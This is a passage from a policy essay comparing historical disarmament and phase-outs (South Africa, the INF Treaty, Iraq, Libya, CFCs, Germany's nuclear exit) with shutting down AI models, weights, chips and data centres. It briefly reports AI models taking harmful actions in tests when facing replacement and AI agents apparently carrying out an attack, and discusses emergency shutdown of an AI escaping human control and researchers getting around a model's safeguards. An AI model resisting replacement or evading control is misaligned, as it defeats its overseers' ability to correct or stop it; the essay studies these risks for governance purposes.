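A larger problem is that Finke imagines relaxation as raising the cap, but better algorithms would already be loosening it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, developers could train models at 243 times the original effective scale by the end of his five years, without anyone having met a condition for relaxation. Negotiators who wanted the limit to hold until then would have to lower the cap on a schedule, and the first relaxation could be to stop lowering it.

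They would also have to change what happens when the parties disagree. Under Finke's proposal, the cap can lapse after five years, so a government that wants to resume the race has a reason to reject every condition the new organisation suggests. Keeping the cap in place until the parties agree to lift it would remove that incentive. The whaling moratorium works this way, and governments that remember how long it has lasted may be unwilling to sign such an agreement for AI.

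## Dismantling weapons and phasing out products

A moratorium leaves existing weapons, factories and stocks in place, so anyone who ends it can resume where they stopped. Decommissioning is harder to reverse, but it takes longer, and outsiders must establish how much existed before they can judge whether all of it is gone. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had scrapped its nuclear weapons, but international inspectors did not formally conclude until 2010 that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use.

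### The steps in order

A supervised decommissioning has seven steps:

1. The owner declares what it has, where it keeps it and how it made it.
2. The owner freezes production and stops moving the declared items, so that inspectors do not have to chase a changing total.
3. Inspectors check whether the declaration is correct (the listed items exist as described) and complete (the list leaves nothing out). Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors cannot visit a site they have never heard of.
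4. The owner destroys the items or converts them to a permitted use.
5. Inspectors confirm the destruction, ideally by watching it.
6. Inspectors keep looking for signs of rebuilding, including at factories whose equipment has other uses.
7. The government deals with the people and firms who lose, through new jobs, compensation or time to adjust.

The last step often has to begin before the others, because people who expect to lose their work or property have a reason to resist or hide things. Few governments have followed the full sequence.

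### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa's apartheid government built seven nuclear devices, most of them in the late 1980s. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) counts five complete weapons, one device fit only for an underground test, and one unfinished device. Kelley is an American nuclear weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully. The devices worked by firing one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Producing this uranium, which is rich in the isotope uranium-235, is the hardest part of making a simple bomb.

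In 1985 South Africa's government decided to build no more than seven nuclear devices, and in February 1989 it stopped producing highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk secretly decided in 1990 to give up the weapons. Technicians then removed the uranium from the devices, recast it into ingots and returned it to the civilian nuclear agency. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and agreed to full IAEA inspections two months later. It declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium but did not reveal what the uranium had been for, since the inspection agreement did not require this.

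Accounts differ on when the dismantling ended. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says South Africa had dismantled the devices by 1991. His earlier study shows that staff kept the weapons intact, without their uranium, until 1993 in case the policy changed. They then cut up the gun barrels and other parts, and de Klerk told parliament about the programme on 24 March 1993. The empty weapons were of little use in the meantime because the uranium was already under inspection.

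An independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, followed the uranium back to the nuclear agency. He did not oversee the destruction of the other components or the technical documents, and Kelley calls that destruction haphazard. Some metal parts went into storage, and the engineers paid little attention to computer codes.

The IAEA therefore had to verify the dismantling after the weapons were already gone. It relied mainly on a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of waste. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the total in the product and the waste.

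Suppose a plant has used 100 tonnes of natural uranium to make uranium enriched to 90%. It made about 292 kg if the waste contains 0.45% uranium-235, or about 347 kg if the waste contains 0.40%. The 55 kg difference is roughly the amount in one South African bomb, so a small error in measuring the waste can hide the loss of enough uranium for a bomb or wrongly suggest that this much is missing.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium balance at two South African enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by a former IAEA official. After de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, inspectors could include the uranium used in it in the balance. By September 1993 they had found that the declared stock was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced. The IAEA credited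 South Africa's cooperation, including its access to disused plants and historical operating records.

Checking the weapons themselves took only about 30 person-days in the field. The engineers had kept a manufacturing file for each device as evidence that it had existed. South Africa granted every visit the inspectors requested, on condition that they did not ask about foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Kelley considers these limits reasonable, but they left a gap, since the same suppliers could have been helping other countries.

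Doubts about the number of weapons remained. *Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995) reported an allegation that South Africa had made 16 devices instead of six, and that right-wing groups held the other ten. Ten more bombs of the same design would have needed about 550 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the uranium balance would almost certainly have shown a gap that large. But the IAEA later lost most of its daily records from the visits, and a clerk destroyed some of the records that were found again. Much of the detailed technical history now depends on Kelley's memory.

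South Africa also did little for its weapons engineers. The newest weapons plant laid off half its staff in 1991. In 1993 Kelley saw the former bomb factory making magnets suitable for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines many countries use to enrich uranium. He suspects this work helped the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, whose smuggling network supplied Libya, but he offers no proof.

### Missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty

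The INF Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries declared their missiles, then destroyed them in front of each other's inspectors. They had destroyed 2,692 by the deadline of 1 June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American.

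The United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to do this work, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues note in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The table shows how the two sides divided their inspections up to June 1994, using figures from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Type of inspection | Purpose | At US sites | At Soviet and former Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compare the declared numbers with what is there | 34 | 117 |
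| Elimination | Watch the destruction | 109 | 137 |
| Closeout | Confirm that banned activity at a site has ended | 27 | 100 |
| Quota | Revisit declared sites at short notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | Watch the exits of a missile factory | 279 | 290 |

The treaty allowed each side 20 quota inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five. Both sides used all 105 inspections they were allowed in the first six years. Once inspectors named a site, the host had an hour to stop moving missiles there and nine hours to get the inspectors there, which left little time to hide a missile.

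The treaty did not cover warheads. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system. The ban on missiles had no end date, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile's range reached the treaty's 500 km threshold and accused the United States of violations involving its missile-defence launchers in Europe. Extending the inspection period might not have settled the dispute, since each side could monitor only one of the other's missile factories. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

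Sixteen days later the United States tested a naval cruise missile from a launcher on land. Both countries had thoroughly destroyed the original missiles, but missiles launched from ships had always been legal, so they had kept most of the technology they needed to rebuild and their breakout time had remained short. Russia promised not to deploy banned missiles before the United States did, but said in August 2025 that it no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

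### Coerced disarmament in Iraq, negotiated disarmament in Libya

Iraq disarmed because it lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council then ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept it under sanctions. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time. Iraq responded with a nuclear declaration a few paragraphs long, which covered only activities it had reported before the war.

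The inspectors had to find the rest themselves. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings before dawn and found progress reports on a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials trapped them in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the documents. Kelley, who helped lead the nuclear inspections in Iraq, estimates that they took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995.

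The inspectors in Iraq feared that their mission would soon end, so they destroyed centrifuge parts and blew up buildings before fully studying them. When they later asked about one of these buildings, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they had blown it up. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is to analyse evidence before destroying it. But waiting was also risky in Iraq, because nobody knew how long access would last.

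In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its missiles and chemical and biological weapons, which made its disarmament harder to verify. It admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons the following year, but until 1995 it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons, but it could not fully document this, so inspectors had to compare fragments and incomplete records with estimates of what it had once owned.

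Cooperation improved in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq released documents it had withheld. It collapsed again in 1998, and inspectors did not return until 2002. By then Iraq was trying to avoid an invasion, so it let the inspectors copy the computer drives of companies that imported military goods. They found that aluminium tubes the United States had linked to centrifuges were for rockets, and that suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. The United States still invaded in March 2003.

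The Iraq Survey Group, the American team that searched the country after the invasion, confirmed nearly all the inspectors' nuclear findings. Kelley rejects the idea that Saddam invited the war by being deliberately ambiguous about his weapons. But Kelley is defending his own team's record, and the survey group reported that Saddam had wanted Iran to remain unsure about Iraq's weapons. Still, Kelley's account of Iraq's cooperation in those last months is first-hand and detailed.

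Libya's disarmament was a negotiated exchange, though under pressure. Libya wanted an end to sanctions and had watched the invasion of Iraq. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. That December, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes and revealed that Pakistan had supplied drawings of a nuclear bomb, which Western intelligence agencies had not known about.

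Kelley and another weapons inspector worked out what equipment Libya would need to build a nuclear bomb, then searched for it. They visited about 20 sites in roughly 30 person-days. Other governments gave them no intelligence on the programme, and every declared site was within about 100 km of Tripoli. The United States removed the centrifuges, and Russia took back fuel from a research reactor.

Kelley reports that Libya stopped cooperating soon after it got the end to sanctions and the renewed oil sales it wanted. The IAEA had meanwhile stopped inspecting missile factories with furnaces that could have melted uranium for a bomb, because the factories did not handle nuclear material. After the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared chemical weapons that he had kept secret.

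Libya had received most of its reward for disarming before inspectors could be sure its declarations were complete, while Iraq could not be confident that compliance would bring any reward. Lifting sanctions in stages, as inspectors finish each check, would address both problems if the governments imposing the sanctions kept their word.

### Libya, Ukraine and the case against disarming

Gaddafi's fate persuaded some governments that disarmament is dangerous. NATO bombed his forces during the 2011 uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described Libya's disarmament as a trick to leave the country defenceless.

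Ukraine is the other standard example. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Bill Clinton, who as US president had pressed Ukraine to give up the weapons, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in what had happened.

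Even apart from these two cases, a state that disarms first is exposed if its rivals later change their minds. They can break a promise overnight, but the disarmed state would need years to replace its nuclear weapons.

One reply is that neither state had a working deterrent to lose. Kelley says that Libya had documents but no system for exploiting them. Moscow controlled the launch codes for Ukraine's missiles, and Ukraine had no plants to maintain the warheads. This reply is convincing for Libya but weaker for Ukraine, which had skilled missile engineers and the weapons on its territory. With enough time and money, Ukraine might have gained control of the weapons, though against the wishes of both Washington and Moscow.

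Others blame the weakness of the promises Ukraine received rather than its disarmament. The Budapest Memorandum did not commit any country to fight for Ukraine, and a binding defence treaty might have deterred Russia. But great powers rarely offer such treaties to states they are trying to disarm, so Ukraine may not have had this option.

South Africa, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons, and no foreign power has invaded them since, but none of the three faced as dangerous a dispute with a neighbour as Ukraine did. South Africa's war in Angola had ended by the time it disarmed, and its army had never had much use for the bombs.

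Iraq may be a stronger warning than Libya, because the United States invaded it in 2003 over weapons Iraq no longer had. It is hard to measure how much any of these cases affected later decisions. Gaddafi's fall in 2011 may help explain why North Korea has not disarmed, but it cannot explain why the country armed, since it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A threatened government is likely to ask for protection that does not depend on its rivals' goodwill, or to keep some ability to rebuild its weapons.

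### The Montreal Protocol's falling limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with products that millions of people used legally every day. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These gases were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The protocol originally required richer countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew and substitutes improved, the parties moved to a complete phase-out.

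| Limit on CFCs | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989 | 1999 |
| 50% cut | Overtaken by faster cuts | 2005 |
| 75% cut | 1994 | None |
| 85% cut | None | 2007 |
| Complete phase-out, with narrow exemptions | 1996 | 2010 |

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries measured their cuts from 1986 levels, and developing countries from their average for 1995 to 1997. A qualified majority of the parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Adding new chemicals takes an amendment, which states have to ratify.

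Developing countries got financial help as well as extra time. Since 1991, richer countries have paid more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the added cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment. Both groups have the same number of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Without this money, countries such as China and India would have had good reason to stay out of the treaty and build up their own CFC industries.

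The parties also restricted trade with states that had not joined. In 1990 they banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, and in 1993 they banned exports to them. They later restricted trade with non-parties in goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would therefore have lost most of its customers. Every UN member state has now joined.

The phase-out of CFCs would not have worked so well without substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell replacements. Some electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water. But a phase-out can shift harm from one product to another if nobody checks the replacements. The first widely used replacements, HCFCs, still damaged the ozone layer a little, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol later phased them out too.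 Another group, HFCs, spared the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those as well.

According to the UN Environment Programme, the world has eliminated about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990. The figure depends largely on governments' own reports, since the Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check, because these gases last long enough that every leak eventually reaches monitoring stations.

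That check revealed serious cheating in 2018. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was falling more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 other scientists traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

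China closed illegal production sites and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their pre-2012 level. The episode suggests that other countries can get a large violator to stop without sending inspectors. But this kind of monitoring can be slow. Old foam releases CFC-11 for decades, which made new emissions hard to distinguish, and about six years passed before anyone reported the increase.

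### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's shutdown of its nuclear power stations shows what it can cost to stop companies that have broken no law. In 2000 the government negotiated a gradual exit with the operators. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each plant could produce, based on a lifetime of about 32 years. The companies kept most of the income they had expected and received no compensation.

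A new government reversed this policy in 2010 and extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the same government ordered the oldest plants to shut down for three months. That summer, parliament withdrew the extension, closed eight reactors permanently and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

The operators sued in several courts. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the three-month shutdown order against RWE's Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing before issuing it. Swedish state-owned Vattenfall also claimed about €4.7 billion before an international tribunal under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors.

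Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the nuclear exit in December 2016. It ruled that the state had restricted the companies' property but had not expropriated it, so they had no right to compensation for the full value of their plants. They were entitled to compensation for lost investments they had made because of the 2010 extension, and for electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to produce but the new closing dates did not.

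Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but in 2020 the court found it inadequate. The government settled with the four operators in March 2021, ten years after the first shutdown order.

| Operator | Compensation (million euros) |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 |
| RWE | 880 |
| EnBW | 80 |
| E.ON (PreussenElektra) | 42.5 |
| Total | about 2,428 |

In return, the companies dropped their remaining claims, including Vattenfall's international case. The compensation was mainly for broken commitments, and Germany would probably have owed the operators nothing if it had kept to its 2002 schedule. The amount did not reflect the full economic cost of the exit, which would include replacement electricity and higher emissions from coal.

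Germany's last three nuclear power reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis. Dismantling the plants will take until well into the 2030s or longer. The operators must pay for the dismantling, and in 2017 they transferred about €24 billion to a public fund that took over the storage of their radioactive waste. Much of the work of decommissioning thus begins only after the reactors shut down, although the waste would have needed storage even without the phase-out.

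### What made destruction checkable

Inspectors could be most confident when they had evidence that the owner could not easily alter. Missiles were large and could be counted, quantities of uranium-235 had to match, and CFC-11 could be measured in the atmosphere whatever governments reported. Inspectors had no comparable measurement for many of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, so they had to rely more on Iraq's statements and incomplete records.

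Verification was also easier when inspectors arrived before the destruction, which is why destruction under the INF Treaty is the best documented of the weapons cases here. South Africa made up for much of the missing evidence by opening its sites and keeping useful records. Iraq lacked such records and had already lost the inspectors' trust. A state that wants to disarm quickly could photograph the items, record their serial numbers and set aside samples for later inspection.

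Even good evidence may not be enough if the other side has no reason to accept it. Kelley says American officials pressed the inspectors in Iraq to declare minor questions unsettled so that inspections would continue indefinitely. Because nobody can prove that a country contains no hidden weapons, an agreement has to specify in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable and who decides. South Africa had an advantage because other governments wanted to believe its programme was over.

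Information is the hardest thing to account for. Inspectors can check missiles against serial numbers and uranium against a material balance, but nothing goes missing when someone copies a document. Libya handed over its bomb drawings, and the United States and Britain took them into secure storage, but Kelley admits that the inspectors had no way of knowing whether those were the only copies.

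## Shutting down AI models, chips and data centres

The owner of an AI system can shut it down by withdrawing the service, deleting the weights, or switching off and dismantling the chips and data centres that run it. Some of these steps are much easier to reverse than others. In June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models offline on the day the US government ordered it to restrict them. It was able to bring them back 19 days later because it still had the weights. Deleting the weights would have made the models much harder to restore, but Anthropic could not have proved to another government that it had deleted every copy.

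### Withdrawing a service

Most people use frontier models through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers. The developer can withdraw a model by refusing to answer requests to it.

The June order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the developer Simon Willison logged one last successful request before the API began returning errors.

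The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic complained that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It then trained an additional filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The withdrawal was closer to a moratorium than a decommissioning, since nothing had been dismantled.

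Companies also tend to keep the weights of the commercial models they retire. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. It removed the model again in February 2026 after two weeks' notice, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, as The Daily Dot's *ChatGPT is retiring some of its models ahead of Valentine’s Day* reported. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar complaints about a newer model in November 2026.

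Such retirements are now routine. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists dozens of models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google plan to withdraw by spring 2027. But retirement "almost never means completely deleting the model", according to Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*

Anthropic promises in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants old models to be available for research and to be able to offer them again. It also cites safety, because some of its models took harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. More speculatively, it says the models might have interests that matter. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January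 2026.

Anthropic's published commitment to keep its models' weights makes no exception for a model that proves dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that keeping such a model's weights could be unacceptably reckless, because somebody might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case. A government that expects to order deletions would be wise to ask for the exception in advance.

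Ending public access to a model also does not show outsiders whether the developer still runs it internally. This limits what any order to withdraw a model can achieve, including one under the EU's power to take models off the market.

### Why nobody can prove that weights are gone

Undeclared copies of model weights are a worse problem than undeclared copies of Libya's bomb drawings, because a government with the drawings still has to produce highly enriched uranium, while someone with the weights needs only the hardware to run them.

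Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors sealed 99.9% of them, the remaining 1,000 would need almost three years to complete a training run that takes 10,000 chips 100 days. But they could run 125 copies of a finished model at once if each copy needed eight chips. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters to contain a trained model.

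Deleting the model would avoid this if everyone could be sure the deletion had worked. The weights of the leading open models, whose developers publish them, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread a model across many chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different stages. To prove deletion, a state would have to show that it had erased all of these copies and that nobody had taken another one earlier.

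Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but Barnett doubts that they would be enough. An attacker might recover weights through a side channel, a physical trace of computation such as a chip's power use. The developer under inspection could do this much more easily than an outsider, since it controls the building and the machines.

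Inspectors could watch technicians destroy every declared drive, but they would have no equivalent of South Africa's uranium balance to reveal an undeclared copy of a model.

Barnett concludes that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, even one it never releases, governments should at least monitor what the developer runs and watch for attempts to copy the weights out. Monitoring could still fail if someone had copied the weights before it began. He thinks never training such a model would be far less burdensome. His definition of a dangerous model is broad and includes models that could substantially help to build one or that somebody could modify to do so. Governments might disagree for years about whether a given model met the definition.

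Deletion can still be useful despite this argument. Fewer copies give thieves fewer chances, and a government may want a domestic company to delete a model even if no rival believes the deletion happened. States have also accepted some uncertainty in other disarmament agreements, but there the items missed could be a few chemical shells from a large arsenal. A single overlooked copy of the weights is enough to preserve the whole model.

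### Published weights

Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can download them. The hosting site can remove the file, which prevents new downloads there but does not affect existing copies. Nobody has a full list of who holds them, and holders can rename, compress or alter the file and run it on their own computers without contacting the developer. TecAdmin recommends open models to businesses partly because a model on one's own server "never gets retired".

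Anthropic tested models other than Fable 5 on the software flaws in Amazon's report and found that several could also identify them, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The US government could get Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, but no order could have had the same effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

If a developer had shared weights with only a few organisations, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to verify that no recipient had made another copy. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Newer models and better defences may make an old model less of a threat, but they do not remove any of its capabilities.

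Two technical measures could reduce the damage if developers applied them before release. One would make a model run only on particular hardware, and the other would prevent people from retraining it to unlock dangerous abilities. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give both their lowest grade for technological readiness, which means that neither has a working prototype.

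### What deletion orders have achieved

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the remedy is meant to stop companies from profiting from such models.

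The best-documented case concerns Everalbum, a company that used customers' pictures from its photo app to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the FTC gave it 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data it had collected from the app's users. The company reported in January 2022 that it had done so. The law firm Weil notes that the order also imposed twenty years of reporting and compliance duties.

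Another law firm, Mintz (2024), takes this report as evidence that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. Mintz is probably right, but its evidence is the company's own statement. The FTC could rely on that statement partly because a company that lies to a regulator risks penalties at home and exposure by its employees. A rival government would have neither advantage unless a treaty provided for inspections and access to staff.

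The FTC later obtained similar orders against other companies, including the education firm Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Rite Aid order extended the deletion requirement to third parties, according to *FTC’s Rite Aid Order*. This closes a gap, but the regulator also has to trust each third party's word that it has complied.

A developer that deletes a model can also build a replacement. An article on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argued after the Everalbum case that large companies could collect new data and rebuild such models within days or weeks. Frontier models take longer. Fithian estimated four to six months of training for Astra, so OpenAI could lose roughly that much time if it deleted Astra but kept its chips, data and code. An order meant to have a lasting effect would also have to cover retraining.

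### Switching off chips and data centres

Chips and data centres are easier to decommission than AI models because they are physical. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with sales records, seal machines or watch workers crush them. A large data centre is visible from the air, and its electricity use shows whether it is running.

Barnett and colleagues, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list the technical measures that governments would need to halt dangerous AI work. In preliminary estimates, they grade each measure's readiness as high if no technological hurdle remains, medium if it still needs significant effort, and low if it has no prototype.

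| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the level of a whole data centre | High |
| Shut down chip factories in a way others can verify | High |
| Gather AI chips in declared data centres | Medium |
| Make chips that can only run models, not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Control what chips do through mechanisms built into them | Low |
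| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

Governments could therefore close a known site with existing methods, but would find it harder to allow some work on its chips while reliably preventing the rest. If states did not trust such selective controls, they could disconnect all their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power was off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models. The hardwired pause would avoid much of that loss by replacing chips gradually.

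How long a shutdown lasts depends on what happens to the chips. An owner could quickly reconnect idle chips. Seals and cameras would reveal the attempt, and moving the chips to another country would make it harder. Only destroying the chips would force the owner to obtain new ones, which would take little time if factories were still making them. The INF Treaty had a similar weakness, since missile makers kept most of their technology.

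For this reason, Barnett and colleagues include a moratorium on chip production among the plans they describe. Rival states could check compliance with satellite images and electricity data, because advanced chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. They suggest that the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if governments did not control existing chips or restrict research. This seems optimistic, because if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after ten years existing chips could do what would have taken about 59,000 times as many at the start. The plan also depends on acting early, since Barnett and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years.

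Inspectors would still have to find undeclared chips. Smuggled chips may have left no sales records, and states might hide others in military data centres or stockpile them before an agreement. Chip tracking would reduce this uncertainty, but ruling out secret data centres would take a government much longer than verifying that a particular one had closed.

### Emergency shutdown

An emergency shutdown has to work within hours or days, for instance because an AI system is running out of human control or because criminals are using one for a large cyberattack. In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues describe four kinds of measure:

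1. Investigators find the hardware the system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address.
2. Companies stop it from spreading or gathering resources. Cloud providers, online banks and freelance work platforms could check that their customers are real people.
3. Authorities switch off the hardware.
4. Operators of stock markets, power grids and supply chains use circuit breakers, safeguards prepared in advance that stop one failure from causing others.

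Switching off the hardware is fairly simple if the system is confined to a few data centres, but may be impossible if copies have spread to personal computers. The appendix suggests research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons on a large scale. Barnett's later paper cites a RAND report that also considers shutting down the global internet, and warns that even this might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

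Measures of this kind could kill people by cutting power to hospitals and water systems. A government would have to be very confident about the danger before using them, and an emergency would leave little time to gain that confidence. It is more practical to prepare for the easy case by deciding in advance who can order a data centre to disconnect, and by rehearsing the disconnection. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that responding quickly will be difficult, since OpenAI took about a week after the attack began to work out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

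### When people depend on the system

The US Department of Defense spent about seven months removing Claude from its systems. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using the company's models immediately. PBS reported that he gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, including Maven, which the armed forces use to analyse intelligence and select targets.

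In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A Reuters report in Air Force Times quoted a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, while others delayed the switch because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle their dispute.

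The Pentagon missed its late-August deadline by about a month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". But several people said in a BBC report that Claude was still widely used, including in operations against Iran, until the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using it (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

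This case can support either side of the argument about dependence. The Pentagon removed a deeply embedded system in well under the 18 months the contractor had feared, and the official claimed that users preferred some of the replacements. But the Pentagon could switch to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If a treaty shut down all the most capable models, users would have to fall back on weaker software or human labour. Keeping several suppliers, as both the official and the law firm Steptoe recommend, protects an organisation against the loss of one company's model but not against a general shutdown.

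If AI models were shut down, a hospital that uses AI to help read scans would immediately need enough staff who could read them unaided. Those skills and staff numbers may have declined after years of reliance on the system, and no government order could restore them quickly. Firms could usually recover more easily, but they might demand compensation, as Germany's nuclear operators did.

Private users can also become attached to a model. A petition to keep GPT-4o reportedly attracted more than 20,000 signatures. A Syracuse University researcher examined nearly 1,500 posts about GPT-4o's first withdrawal and found that more than a fifth of the users called the model a companion. The posts came from people who felt strongly enough to write, so they are weak evidence about most users, but a small, determined group helped reverse that withdrawal.

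A timetable like the one for CFCs would give users time to adapt, but a dangerous system might have to stop at once. Governments could require hospitals and other essential services to keep a tested way of working without AI, though this would mean paying for staff and equipment that seem unnecessary while the AI works. Governments could also leave safe existing models running, as Barnett recommends, which would confine the disruption to people who rely on the most dangerous ones.

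### Which shutdowns can be proved

| Object | Can the owner prove it is gone? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Yes, users can see that it has stopped | The weights, and use inside the company |
| Declared chips | Yes, if inspectors watch their destruction | Undeclared chips |
| Known data centre | Yes, through inspections, images and power use | Chips moved elsewhere |
| Weights that only the developer holds | In part, for the copies inspectors know about | Any hidden or stolen copy |
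| Published weights | No | Copies held by unknown people |

Proof that chips and data centres have been shut down covers particular sites and machines, and a whole country's stock would be much harder to verify. Even so, a government worried about a trained model can learn more from inspecting the hardware that could run it than from a certificate of deletion. Inspection works best for models that need data-centre chips. If people could run a dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to monitor homes and offices as well.

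## Writing a treaty that changes what states do

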